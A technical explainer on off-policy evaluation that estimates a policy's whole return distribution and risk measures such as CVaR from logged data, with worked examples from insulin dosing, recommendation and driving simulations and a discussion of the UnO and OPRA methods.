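# Estimating a policy's full performance distribution from logged data before deployment

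## What an operator needs to know before a new policy goes live

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) uses data gathered under one decision policy to estimate how another would perform. Operators use it where trying a policy out is expensive or could harm people. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) give medicine, digital advertising and recommendation systems as examples in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. Most OPE methods estimate only the average outcome. Cumulative distribution OPE estimates the whole distribution of outcomes, including how often bad outcomes occur and how bad they are.

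A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the probability of taking each available action. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) describes a case with six diabetes patients. Every hour, the policy receives a patient's average blood glucose, calorie intake and exercise over the past hour, and picks one of four insulin doses. The reward is 0 if the patient's glucose stays in the normal range and negative otherwise. One complete run of decisions is an episode. Its return is the weighted sum of its rewards, G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and gives later rewards less weight when it is below 1. In a one-step problem, such as choosing a single item for a home page, the return is that one reward.

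The log records the situation, the action taken and the resulting reward for each past episode. The policy that chose those actions is the behaviour policy, β, and the policy to be evaluated is the target policy, π. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a streaming service shows each visitor one prominent recommendation, and its engineers want to evaluate a new recommender before any user sees its recommendations. If a user was shown a podcast, the log contains their reaction to it, but not the reaction they would have had to the audiobook that the new recommender would have shown. *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) states the medical version formally. Each person has one potential outcome with treatment and one without, and an observer sees only the outcome of the action taken.

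The longer the episode, the more the logged data differ from what the target policy would encounter. A different insulin dose at nine o'clock leads to a different glucose level at ten, so the target policy would soon face situations that are rare in the log. Averaging the logged returns gives the performance of β, the policy that produced the log, and the operator probably knew that already.

### From the average to the whole distribution

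The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the return is

F(t) = P(G ≤ t),

the probability that an episode returns t or less. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate this function first because an analyst can compute everything else from it. A rule that turns a distribution into one number is a risk functional. Four of them matter most here:

- the mean, μ = E[G];
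- the variance, E[(G − μ)²];
- the quantile at level u, also called value-at-risk: q(u), the smallest t at which F(t) ≥ u;
- the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes: CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 0 to α.

Here, α always denotes the worst fraction of outcomes. These are the lowest returns, as in the formula above, or the highest costs, in which case u runs from 1 − α to 1. Other conventions are common. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, reverse the sign so that a loss is positive, and use the name "expected shortfall" for a quantity they prove is the same as CVaR. Some authors write 95% where others write 5%.

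Now take two policies. Policy A returns 10 in every episode. Policy B returns 12 with probability 0.95 and −28 with probability 0.05.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 0 | 76 |
| Median | 10 | 12 |
| 10% quantile | 10 | 12 |
| 5% CVaR | 10 | −28 |
| 10% CVaR | 10 | −8 |

An operator who estimates only the mean gets about 10 for both policies and has no reason to prefer either. If B's usual return were 12.1 instead of 12, its mean would be 10.095, and the operator would release B.

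The quantile doesn't help much either. At the 10% level, B looks better than A, and its 10% quantile would be the same if its rare outcome were −2,800. Acerbi and Tasche count this among the defects of value-at-risk, which does not account for how severe a loss is.

CVaR does take account of it, but needs some care when many episodes share the same return. The worst tenth of B's episodes consists of the 5% that return −28 and another 5% that return 12, so the 10% CVaR is (0.05 × (−28) + 0.05 × 12) / 0.10 = −8. Averaging all outcomes at or below the 10% quantile gives 10 instead, because that quantile is 12 and every episode is included. The sample formula that Chandak and colleagues print adds up the same outcomes and divides by α, which gives 100 for B, although B never returns more than 12. Both shortcuts work for smooth distributions. The integral works for all distributions, and Acerbi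 and Tasche prove that it changes continuously with α, so a small change of level cannot make the measured risk jump.

### Decisions that turn on the difference

In driving, the more dangerous choice can have the higher average return. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) describes a simulated task with two routes to a goal, where each step deducts 1 from the return, a crash deducts 40, and arriving adds 300. The direct route takes 91 steps and crosses twelve hazard cells, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash. The safe detour takes 136 steps. The direct route has the higher expected return, 169.4 against 164, but ends in a crash about 13.5% of the time. Crashes therefore make up the entire worst tenth of its outcomes, and its 10% CVaR is below −40, compared with 164 for the detour.

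Real accidents are much rarer than that, so the choice of α matters. *SCOPE-RL* (Kiyohara, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software library for OPE, argues that a self-driving car must avoid catastrophic accidents even when their probability is under 0.1%. If one trip in a thousand ends in a catastrophe, a 5% CVaR averages each catastrophe with 49 ordinary trips. An operator worried about such events needs a far smaller α or an estimate of the event's probability.

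In medicine, too, poor performance in the tail of a treatment policy can have serious consequences for patients, as Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. Yet studies usually judge treatment policies by their mean return. *Smart Imitator*, a study of learned treatment policies for sepsis and type 2 diabetes, estimates the policies' expected returns from clinicians' decisions. Shi compares insulin policies learned under ten different models by estimated expected return, which ranges from −90.82 to −52.57. An expected return of −52.57 could come from patients whose glucose is always slightly too high or from patients who do well for days and then have a dangerous low, and a doctor would not consider those two policies equal.

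In medicine, even a perfect CDF doesn't show who is worse off under the new policy than under the old one. It can show that 5% of patients fare badly under B, but not which patients B has harmed. *Treatment Effect Risk* studies the average effect among the worst-affected fraction of people. Because nobody is observed under both treatments, data cannot determine this average exactly, so the paper derives bounds on it.

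Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, a bank that uses its own risk models must compute expected shortfall every day at the 97.5th percentile, which covers the worst 2.5% of outcomes (α = 2.5%). Two trading policies with the same average profit can therefore need very different amounts of capital if their tails differ.

For recommendations, the choice is less obvious. Kiyohara and colleagues want a recommender to be consistently good rather than outstanding on some days and poor on others, which favors A. Chandak and colleagues propose the median and other quantiles for recommendation because the data are noisy, and B has the higher median, 12 to A's 10. The choice depends largely on what −28 represents. If it is a dull playlist, the service can tolerate one in every twenty. The distribution doesn't show whether such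 an outcome is acceptable, but an operator who has only the mean wouldn't know to consider it.

Most existing tools, however, estimate only a policy's expected return. The confidence intervals in Shi's survey of OPE are for the expected return, and *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) still describes this focus as typical of existing methods.

### Spread of outcomes and error of the estimate

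"Uncertainty" can mean two things here, and confusing them leads to bad decisions. The first is the spread of outcomes under the policy. Policy B usually returns 12 but sometimes returns −28, and it would still do so even if the operator knew everything about it. The second is the error of the estimate, which is the gap between the distribution computed from a finite log and the true one. Zhang and colleagues draw the true and estimated return distributions as two curves. The width of the true curve is the spread, and the distance between the quantiles of the two curves is the error.

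If an operator could watch B itself for 100 episodes, the standard error of the average return would be √(76/100), or about 0.87. With 10,000 episodes it would fall to about 0.09, and a 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from roughly 9.8 to 10.2. The variance of the returns would still be 76, and no episode of B ever returns a value inside that interval. Even with such a precise estimate of the mean, the operator couldn't predict how the next patient or trip will turn out.

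Different fields use different names for the spread and the error. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists "irreducible", "aleatoric" and "risk" for the spread, and "reducible" and "epistemic" for the error. It also contains a proof that an agent can make arbitrarily bad decisions if it uses a learned return distribution in place of its uncertainty about the mean. Using uncertainty about the mean in place of the return distribution can also fail.

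A risk measure doesn't protect against estimation error when it is itself estimated from data. In the driving task, one of the simulated agents chose its route by CVaR, computed on estimated crash probabilities. The true crash probability in each hazard cell was 1.2%. With 67 observations per cell, which contained 0.8 crashes on average, the agent still took the direct route because its data happened to contain too few crashes. It avoided the hazard reliably only with at least 167 observations per cell, or about two crashes.

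### Importance weights and overlap

How can data from β inform anyone about π? The most direct answer is to count each record more or less heavily, according to how much more or less often π would have taken the logged action. The factor is the importance weight,

w = π(a | x) / β(a | x),

where a is the logged action and x the situation. The denominator, the probability with which β took the logged action, is the propensity. For an episode with several decisions, the weight is the product of these ratios over all of them.

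Suppose a clinic has two treatments. The old one always returns 10, and the new one has policy B's outcomes: 12 in 95% of cases and −28 in 5%. The behaviour policy gave the old treatment 80% of the time and the new one 20%, while the target policy would give them 40% and 60% of the time. Records of the old treatment therefore get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and records of the new one get 0.6/0.2 = 3. A typical log of 100 patients has 80 on the old treatment and 20 on the new, one of whom had the bad outcome. Weighting raises the estimated frequency of that outcome from 1% to 3%, which is its true frequency under the target policy (0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03). The same weights correct the share of returns below any threshold, and so the whole CDF.

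That log was typical, but individual logs vary. Each record has a 1% chance of being a bad outcome, so about 37% of such logs contain none, and the estimated frequency is then zero whatever the weights. If a log contains two bad outcomes, the estimate is 6%.

Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size, a common measure of how much data an estimate rests on. It is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. For the typical log it is 100²/200 = 50, half the number of patients. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions*, a review of devices that help a failing heart to pump, recommends reporting this number beside every offline estimate. It says the advice comes from other fields and has not yet been tested in this one.

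An estimate can be much less accurate when the behaviour policy rarely shows the items the target policy picks. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues, the target policy picks uniformly among the ten best of 10,000 items. A behaviour policy that picks uniformly among all 10,000 shows one of those ten in one record per thousand on average, and each such record gets a weight of 1,000. With 1,000 records, the estimate often depends on a single user, and is zero if that user ignored the item and one if the user accepted it. A behaviour policy that concentrated on the ten items with the best estimated rewards was as accurate with 1,000 records as the uniform policy was with 100,000.

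If the clinic had never given the new treatment, the weight would have a zero in its denominator and the log would hold no record to apply it to. Overlap rules this out by requiring that β sometimes take every action that π would take. Without overlap, more data may not reduce the error. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, using a construction in which all the data come from one region and the question concerns another. No amount of further data from the first region reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from the second removes it. If a small share η of the data comes from the second region, the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/η. For the clinic, data from a few patients on the new treatment would help more than data from another ten thousand on the old one.

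Evaluation by reweighting rests on four standing assumptions:

- Overlap: in every situation, β gives a probability above zero to each action that π might take.
- Recorded propensities: the log holds the probability with which β took each logged action, which automated systems can usually supply and human decision-makers cannot.
- An unchanged environment: the same action in the same situation has the same distribution of results after release as it had in the log.
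- Independent episodes: what happens in one episode has no influence on another.

An operator who has the action probabilities of both the old and new policies can check their overlap before looking at any outcomes. But the operator can't tell from an old log whether next month's patients or users will respond as last month's did.

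## Reweighting logged episodes: insulin dosing in a diabetes simulator

The Universal Off-Policy Estimator (UnO), which Chandak and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2021, estimates the complete CDF of the target policy's return by applying importance weights to whole episodes. One of their test cases is a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the operator has records from one way of dosing insulin and wants to know how another would do, including on its worst days. UnO uses the return of each logged episode, the propensities of the logged actions, and the target policy's probabilities for those same actions, without needing a model of the patient's body.

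### From logged episodes to a CDF

Let h stand for one complete episode that could occur, with all its situations, actions and rewards, and let g(h) be its return. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. The probability that the target policy returns at most t is the total probability of all episodes whose return is at most t:

F(t) = Σ P(h | π) · 1{g(h) ≤ t}, summed over all possible episodes h.

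The logged episodes come from β, so the next step multiplies and divides each term by the probability of the same episode under β:

F(t) = Σ P(h | β) · [P(h | π) / P(h | β)] · 1{g(h) ≤ t}.

Overlap makes this division legitimate, because it ensures that β could have produced every episode that π could produce.

The ratio in square brackets looks impossible to compute. The probability of an episode depends on how glucose responds to insulin, on when the patient eats and on much else that nobody knows exactly. But all of this is the same under both policies. The probability of an episode is a product: the probability of the first situation, times that of the first action, times that of the resulting reward and next situation, and so on. Only the action probabilities differ between π and β. Everything else cancels, which leaves the episode's importance weight, written ρ:

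ρ = [π(a₀ | x₀) / β(a₀ | x₀)] × [π(a₁ | x₁) / β(a₁ | x₁)] × … , with one factor for each decision.

F(t) is therefore the average of ρ · 1{G ≤ t} over the episodes that β generates. A log of n episodes gives a sample average in its place:

F̂(t) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ · 1{Gᵢ ≤ t}, with i running from 1 to n.

The estimate at t is the total weight of the episodes with a return of t or less, divided by the number of episodes in the log. As a function of t, it is a step function that rises by ρᵢ/n at each logged return.

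Chandak and colleagues prove that F̂ is unbiased, meaning that F̂(t), averaged over all the logs β might have produced, equals F(t) at every t. They also prove that the largest gap between the two curves shrinks to zero as the log grows. Because the environment's part of the ratio cancels, both results hold even if the policies see only part of the patient's state or different behaviour policies produced different episodes. They depend on recorded propensities. If the operator has to estimate the propensities from the data, F̂ is no longer unbiased and the guaranteed bounds described below no longer apply.

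### Weighting outcomes and weighting counts

Older methods multiply each return Gᵢ by its weight ρᵢ. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the target policy's mean return, but the products are not a sample of that policy's returns. Chandak, Shankar and Thomas (2021) show why with a small example in *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation*.

Suppose that action a always returns 1 and action b always returns 0. The target policy always takes a, so its return is always 1 and its variance is 0. The behaviour policy chooses a or b with equal probability. Each logged a gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and each logged b a weight of 0, so the weighted returns are 2 and 0, equally often, though the target policy never returns either value. Their mean is 1, which matches the target policy's mean, but their variance is also 1, and more data will not bring it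 closer to 0.

Multiplying an indicator by the weight changes how much an episode counts but keeps its return the same, whereas multiplying the return by the weight would change the return itself. In the coin example, half of the logged episodes return 1 and each has a weight of 2, so the estimated probability of a return of 1 is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The episodes that returned 0 have a weight of 0, so the estimate exactly matches the target policy's distribution.

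### Five episodes by hand

With the curve F̂ in hand, an operator can compute any risk functional on it as if it were the true CDF. This is a plug-in estimate. Sort the logged returns from lowest to highest and let pᵢ = ρᵢ/n be the height of the step at the return Gᵢ. UnO's plug-in formulas are then:

- mean: μ̂ = Σ pᵢGᵢ;
- variance: Σ pᵢ(Gᵢ − μ̂)²;
- quantile at level u: q̂(u), the lowest logged return at which F̂ is at least u, or the highest logged return if F̂ never gets that far;
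- CVaR: (1/α) Σ pᵢGᵢ, over all returns up to and including q̂(α).

The CVaR formula that gave 100 for policy B also causes trouble here. The five episodes below are invented, and the calculation does not come from any of the papers.

| Return | Weight | Step (weight / 5) | F̂ | Normalised step | Normalised CDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.455 |
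| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.182 | 0.636 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.091 | 0.727 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.273 | 1.000 |

The fourth column ends at 1.1, which would mean that the return is at most 6 with a probability of 110%. Importance weights average 1 over all possible logs, but seldom exactly 1 in any single log. The self-normalised estimator corrects this by dividing by the sum of the weights, here 5.5, instead of by the number of episodes:

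F̄(t) = Σ ρᵢ · 1{Gᵢ ≤ t} / Σ ρᵢ.

Normalising usually makes the estimate less variable, but it introduces bias. If the log has only one episode, the weight cancels and F̄ becomes a single step at that episode's return, so on average F̄ describes β instead of π. The bias disappears as the log grows. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) applies both estimators to one-step decisions. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) analyses the normalised estimator using the distance between the average weight and 1, which is 0.1 in the example.

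| | From F̂ | From the normalised CDF |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.1 | 1.91 |
| Variance | 11.93 | 10.81 |
| Median | 1 | 3 |
| 50% CVaR, UnO's main formula | −1.4 | −0.18 |
| 50% CVaR, splitting the last step | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The weighted returns are −4, 0.5, 3, 2 and 9. Their mean is also 2.1, but their variance is 17.64. No logged episode had a return as low as −4 or as high as 9.

Normalising barely changes the mean but moves the median from 1 to 3. F̂ reaches exactly 0.5 at a return of 1, while the normalised curve is only at 0.455 there and doesn't reach 0.5 until the next logged return, 3. With so few episodes, a quantile can only jump from one logged return to another.

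The two values of −0.18 and −1.0 come from the same curve. On the normalised curve, the worst half of outcomes consists of 36.4% at −2, 9.1% at 1, and another 4.5% at 3. The step at 3 is 18.2% high, so only a quarter of it belongs to the worst half. UnO's main formula counts all of it. It adds up 63.6% of the outcomes, divides by 50%, and gets −0.18. Splitting the step gives

(0.364 × (−2) + 0.091 × 1 + 0.045 × 3) / 0.5 = −1.0.

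Chandak and colleagues give a more general formula in an appendix:

q̂(α) − (1/α) Σ pᵢ · max(0, q̂(α) − Gᵢ).

This formula starts at the quantile and subtracts the shortfalls of the returns below it. For the five episodes it gives 3 − 2 × (0.364 × 5 + 0.091 × 2) = −1.0, the same result as splitting the step. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) uses the mirror image of this formula for costs.

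The general formula is safer even when the true distribution is smooth, because the distribution estimated from a finite log is always a step function, and one of its steps will nearly always straddle the level α. The error is small if every step is small. But one episode with a very large weight can make a very tall step, and if its return is low, that step may well be the one that straddles α.

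### Biased measures from an unbiased curve

F̂ is unbiased, but most measures computed from it are biased. The mean is an exception because it is a weighted sum of the steps. The variance is biased because it involves the square of the estimated mean, and the average of a square differs from the square of an average.

In the coin example, a log of two episodes can contain the actions aa, ab, ba or bb, all equally likely. The values of F̂(1) for these logs are 2, 1, 1 and 0, which average to the correct value of 1. The plug-in variances are 2, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.5, while the true variance is 0. In the first log, the two steps at a return of 1 have a total height of 2, so the estimated mean is 2 and both episodes appear to lie one unit away from it. As the log grows, the bias shrinks along with the error in F̂.

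Chandak, Shankar and Thomas remove the bias only from the variance estimate. They write the variance as E[G²] − (E[G])² and estimate E[G²] by the average of ρᵢGᵢ². To estimate (E[G])², they split the log into two halves, compute a weighted estimate of the mean from each, and multiply the two estimates. Since the halves are independent, the product is correct on average. For the four logs in the coin example, this variance estimator gives −2, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0, the true variance.

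But a variance can't be −2, and replacing negative estimates with zero reintroduces a bias. Unbiasedness describes the average over many logs, and the operator has only one. If that log is aa, the plug-in and split estimates are equally far from the truth, but only the split estimate is obviously wrong.

In longer episodes, the variance estimator can also leave out some of the weighting. Squaring a return produces products of rewards from pairs of time steps, and the probability of seeing each pair depends only on the actions up to the later step. The estimator therefore drops the probability ratios for actions after that step, which reduces noise without introducing bias.

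The same paper contains a method for bounding averages when a few weights are huge. If returns are non-negative, cutting off all values of ρG above some limit can only reduce the average, so a lower bound for the trimmed values is also valid for the original ones. An upper bound for the trimmed values may be too low for the original ones, so Chandak, Shankar and Thomas first subtract the largest possible return from every return. All weighted values are then zero or negative, and cutting off the extreme negative ones can only raise the average. After computing the upper bound, they add that amount back, which is correct because the weights average 1 over all possible logs.

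### A band around the whole curve

The operator doesn't yet know how far the estimated CDF, F̂, is from the true one. If the n returns came from the target policy itself, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would bound the largest gap between the two. But the inequality applies only when every step in the estimated CDF has height 1/n. The steps of F̂ have different heights that rarely sum to 1, and the operator may not know how large a step could be.

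UnO starts with a few selected values of the return, called key points. At a key point κ, the unknown F(κ) is the mean of ρ · 1{G ≤ κ}, so any valid confidence interval for a mean can be used. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) uses the same reduction, with the target at a fixed threshold being the mean of a yes-or-no outcome under the new policy. UnO takes its intervals from earlier work by Thomas and others on bounding the mean return, which also trims the largest weighted values. If the intervals' failure probabilities add up to at most 5%, all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 95%.

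The rest of the band follows because a CDF never decreases. Suppose returns always lie between −10 and 10, and there are two key points. At 0, the interval for F runs from 0.1 to 0.4, and at 5 it runs from 0.6 to 0.9. Between 0 and 5, F must then be at least 0.1 and at most 0.9. Below 0 it is at most 0.4, and above 5 it is at least 0.6. These limits form two staircases, with the true CDF between them.

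To bound a risk measure, UnO finds its lowest and highest values among all the CDFs that fit between the staircases. For the mean, quantiles and CVaR, the two staircases themselves give the bounds. The upper staircase puts as much probability as possible on low returns, with 0.4 at −10, 0.5 just above 0 and 0.1 just above 5, which gives a mean of −3.5. The lower staircase puts 0.1 at 0, 0.5 at 5 and 0.4 at 10, for a mean of 6.5. The variance is highest on a curve that follows the upper staircase at low returns and then crosses to the lower one, which pushes probability out to both ends. It is lowest on a curve that starts on the lower staircase and crosses to the upper one, which concentrates probability in the middle.

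| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.5 | 6.5 |
| Median | 0 | 5 |
| 20% CVaR | −10 | 2.5 |
| Variance | 1.25 | 84 |

If the true CDF is inside the band, every row is correct, including any the operator adds later, so the whole table holds with a probability of at least 95%. With four separate 95% intervals, the probability that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%. Bias in the plug-in estimates doesn't affect the bounds, which come from the band. Some other error bounds require a measure to change only slowly with the CDF, but UnO's don't.

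The example also shows why bad tails are hard to rule out. The band allows 40% of the probability to lie at −10, so the lower bound on the 20% CVaR is −10, the worst possible return. It stays there until the upper limit on F at the lowest key point drops below 20%. For a 1% CVaR, there would have to be enough data to establish that fewer than 1% of episodes fall at or below that point. Until then, the bound equals whatever worst return was assumed at the start, and would be −1,000 if that were the assumption.

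Chandak and colleagues note that, for small α, the upper bound on CVaR does not depend on the assumed lowest and highest returns. Evaluators can therefore use the log to show that a policy is dangerous without assuming how bad its outcomes could get, but they need a known worst case to show that it is safe.

The operator also has to choose the key points. Adding more of them shrinks the gaps that the staircases leave between key points, but each interval then needs a smaller failure probability and becomes wider. UnO uses 5% of the log to search for the positions and failure probabilities that minimize the band's area, and computes the band from the other 95%. The band is valid for any key points chosen independently of the data used to compute the intervals. In the experiments, the number of key points is the logarithm of the number of episodes, which is about 11 for 95,000 episodes. An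 operator who cares only about CVaR can choose the key points to tighten that bound, which favors points at the low end of the returns.

Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, note that UnO's band doesn't require a known maximum weight, but they identify three limitations. First, the band need not shrink to the true CDF, F, as the log grows, because even if the operator knew F exactly at a fixed set of key points, F could still rise anywhere between them. Second, the theory doesn't cover a behaviour policy that learns from earlier outcomes while it collects the data. Third, the 95% guarantee applies to a sample size set in advance, so an operator who recomputes the band every Monday and releases the policy the first time the result looks good doesn't have that guarantee. For one-step decisions, Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct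 a band without these limitations.

### What the bootstrap gains and gives up

UnO's guaranteed bounds are often wide, so Chandak and colleagues also offer approximate bounds based on the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws n episodes from the log at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It computes the normalised CDF and the risk measure from this sample, then repeats the process many times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval, which UnO adjusts for bias and skewness.

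The resulting intervals are much narrower because they don't have to allow for every curve that fits inside a band, or divide a 5% failure probability among a dozen key points. But their coverage is no longer guaranteed, so a nominal 95% interval can miss the true value more than 5% of the time, particularly with small logs. Each risk measure also needs its own interval.

The bootstrap has a further problem with tail risk, because resampling can't produce an outcome that the log doesn't contain. If the clinic's log contains no bad outcomes, the bootstrap would estimate their frequency as zero every time, with no uncertainty. The guaranteed interval for the same log would still extend above zero.

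### Tests in three simulated tasks

The diabetes simulator is an open-source version of one that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. An episode is one day in the life of a virtual patient, and differential equations update the patient's body minute by minute. The insulin dose comes from a formula based on the instructions that people with diabetes follow before a meal:

dose = (current glucose − target glucose) / CF + meal size / CR.

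CF and CR are two settings that have to suit the individual patient. Suppose glucose is 180, the target is 120, the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, CF is 30 and CR is 15. The dose is then 2 + 4 = 6 units. If CR were 7.5, the dose would be 10 units, which could be dangerous for this patient. The policy chooses the two settings, and the formula calculates the dose from them. In their earlier variance study, Chandak, Shankar and Thomas point out that this makes the task effectively a single decision, even though the simulation runs for a whole day.

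In the recommender task, the policy picks an item from a fixed list, and the reward represents the user's interest in that item. Users' interests are stable in the version discussed here. In the gridworld, an agent moves across a continuous area in one of eight directions, with some randomness in where it ends up. The agent sees only part of its true state. The gridworld's log comes from two behaviour policies.

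Chandak and colleagues ran 30 trials comparing UnO with two specialised methods, one that bounds only the mean and the variance-only method described above. UnO's guaranteed bounds had to hold simultaneously for the mean, variance, quantile and CVaR, with an overall failure rate of 5%. The specialised bounds and the bootstrap intervals don't hold jointly, so each had to meet a failure rate of 1.25%, a quarter of 5%.

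UnO's estimates of the CDF and of all four measures were close to the true values. Its guaranteed bounds on the mean were competitive with those of the method built only for the mean. For the variance, UnO often needed about a tenth as much data as the specialised method. This is surprising because UnO's allowed probability of failure has to cover the whole CDF. Chandak and colleagues explain that the variance-only bound contains the square of a weighted mean, which squares the weights, while UnO's intervals use each weight only once. If that is right, UnO's advantage should be larger for longer episodes, since weights can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

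The variance and CVaR needed more data than the median, as the two-key-point example would suggest. The upper bound on the variance was among the slowest to tighten, because it depends on how much probability could lie at both extremes. The lower bound improved faster because it benefits immediately from the constraint that a CDF stays between 0 and 1. Unfortunately, an operator would normally need the upper bound, to know that the variance is not too high.

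The earlier variance study used similar tasks and 100 trials. Its guaranteed intervals missed the true variance no more often than they should but were wide. Its bootstrap intervals were tighter, but their error rates sometimes exceeded 5%. The variance of the weighted returns, which weights the outcomes instead of the counts, was so wrong that it fell outside the plotted range in all three tasks. The simple plug-in estimate did much better. It was nearly unbiased in the recommender and the gridworld, and noticeably biased only in the diabetes task with small samples, so the bias that the split estimator removes was often small.

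The diabetes and recommender tasks favoured reweighting because the behaviour policy was an equal mixture of the target policy and a uniformly random one. It therefore took every action at least half as often as the target policy would, so no single decision could have a weight above 2. In the streaming example from Douglas and colleagues, the relevant records had weights of 1,000. The diabetes results show that UnO works when the old policy already behaves much like the new one, but they provide little evidence about how it would perform with data from a clinic whose doctors almost never chose the new settings.

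The plots of the estimated CDFs also used a generous amount of data, about 95,000 episodes. Each episode in the diabetes simulator is a day, so that amounts to 260 patient-years of records. A real clinic would also need to have chosen its doses partly at random and recorded the probabilities. If it counted successive days of the same patient as separate episodes, those episodes would not be independent.

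## Which risk measures can be bounded: one-step decisions built from classification data

An operator who is still collecting a log can work out how many records will be enough with a simple formula from Off-Policy Risk Assessment (OPRA), which Audrey Huang and colleagues introduced in 2021 in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*. UnO has no such formula, because the width of its band depends on the data and on the key points.

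OPRA is for contextual bandits, one-step problems in which a choice does not affect the next situation, so the importance weight is a single ratio, w.

OPRA first estimates the target policy's CDF. It then computes ε such that, with a chosen probability, the estimated CDF is within ε of the true one everywhere. Finally, it computes each risk measure from the estimated CDF, with a margin of error of L · ε, where L is a constant that depends on the measure.

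The simplest version of OPRA uses the same weighted estimate as UnO, F̂, but clips it at 1. Clipping can't increase the error, because the true CDF never exceeds 1. But if the weights add up to less than n, the curve ends below 1. The formula for the mean in the next subsection assigns the missing probability to the highest possible outcome, which is optimistic for returns.

### One error bound for many risk measures

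A risk functional ρ is L-Lipschitz if, for any two CDFs,

|ρ(F₁) − ρ(F₂)| ≤ L · (the largest gap between F₁(t) and F₂(t) at any t).

If the estimated CDF is within ε of the true one, the plug-in estimate of any such measure is within L · ε of its true value. As with UnO's band, all the margins hold simultaneously, however many measures the operator adds.

The constants follow from writing each measure as an integral of the CDF. Suppose every outcome lies between 0 and D, and two CDFs differ by at most ε at every t in this range.

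The mean is the area above the CDF:

μ = ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt.

A gap of at most ε over a width of D changes this area by at most Dε, so the constant for the mean is D.

The variance is E[G²] − μ², and its first part is

E[G²] = ∫ 2t · (1 − F(t)) dt.

The first part changes by at most ε · ∫ 2t dt = D²ε. The second part changes by μ₁² − μ₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ + μ₂). The first factor is at most Dε and the second at most 2D, so this change is at most 2D²ε. The two changes add up to at most 3D²ε, so the constant is 3D².

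For the average of the lowest fraction α of returns, the integral is

CVaR(α) = ∫ max(0, 1 − F(t)/α) dt.

This equals the earlier definition but integrates over outcomes instead of quantile levels. Dividing F by α magnifies any error in F by 1/α, so the constant is D/α. The constant is the same when the measure covers the highest costs. When α denotes the confidence level, as in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, the constant becomes D/(1 − α).

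With D = 1, the constants are 1 for the mean, 3 for the variance and 20 for the 5% CVaR. For the worst 0.1% of outcomes, which matter most in self-driving, the constant is 1,000.

Several other families of measures have such constants:

- Mean-variance adds λ times the variance to the mean, with a negative λ if the operator wants to penalize variable returns. Its constant is D + 3|λ|D². Huang and colleagues print 1 + 3λD², which is right only for D = 1 and positive λ, and *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning* gives the correct form.
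- Distortion risk measures, ∫ g(1 − F(t)) dt, transform probabilities with an increasing function g that runs from 0 to 1. If the slope of g never exceeds m, the constant is mD. The mean and CVaR are special cases.
- Prospect-theory measures apply separate value functions and distortions to gains and losses, relative to a reference point. Their constant is the steepest slope of the distortions times the sum of the values of the largest gain and the largest loss.

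The limit on the slope excludes some established measures, such as the proportional hazard measure. Its function g(s) = sᶜ, with c below 1, is infinitely steep at zero. With c = ½, consider the difference between a policy that always yields 0 and one that yields D with probability one in a million. Their CDFs differ by at most 0.000001, but the measure differs by 0.001D, which is 1,000D times the CDF difference. This ratio grows without limit as the event becomes rarer, so no constant can bound it.

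Every constant contains D, so OPRA needs known limits on the outcomes. If the worst possible cost is 1,000 instead of 1, the margin for the mean is 1,000 times as wide and the margin for the variance is a million times as wide.

### Quantiles can jump

Quantiles are not Lipschitz functions of the CDF. Suppose a policy returns 0 with probability p and D otherwise. If p = 0.05, the CDF reaches 0.05 at a return of 0, so the 5% quantile is 0. If p = 0.049, the CDF doesn't reach 0.05 until D, so the 5% quantile is D. The CDFs differ by only 0.001, but the quantiles differ by the whole range of outcomes. As p approaches 0.05 from below, the gap between the CDFs shrinks to zero, but the quantiles still differ by D.

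The 5% CVaR changes much less. It is 0 when p = 0.05 and rises to 0.02D when p = 0.049, because the worst 5% of outcomes then consists of 4.9% at 0 and 0.1% at D, which average to 0.02D. This change equals D/0.05 times 0.001, so the constant D/α can't be smaller.

A bound on the CDF still gives an interval for a quantile. If the estimated curve is within ε of the true one everywhere, then

q̂(u − ε) ≤ q(u) ≤ q̂(u + ε).

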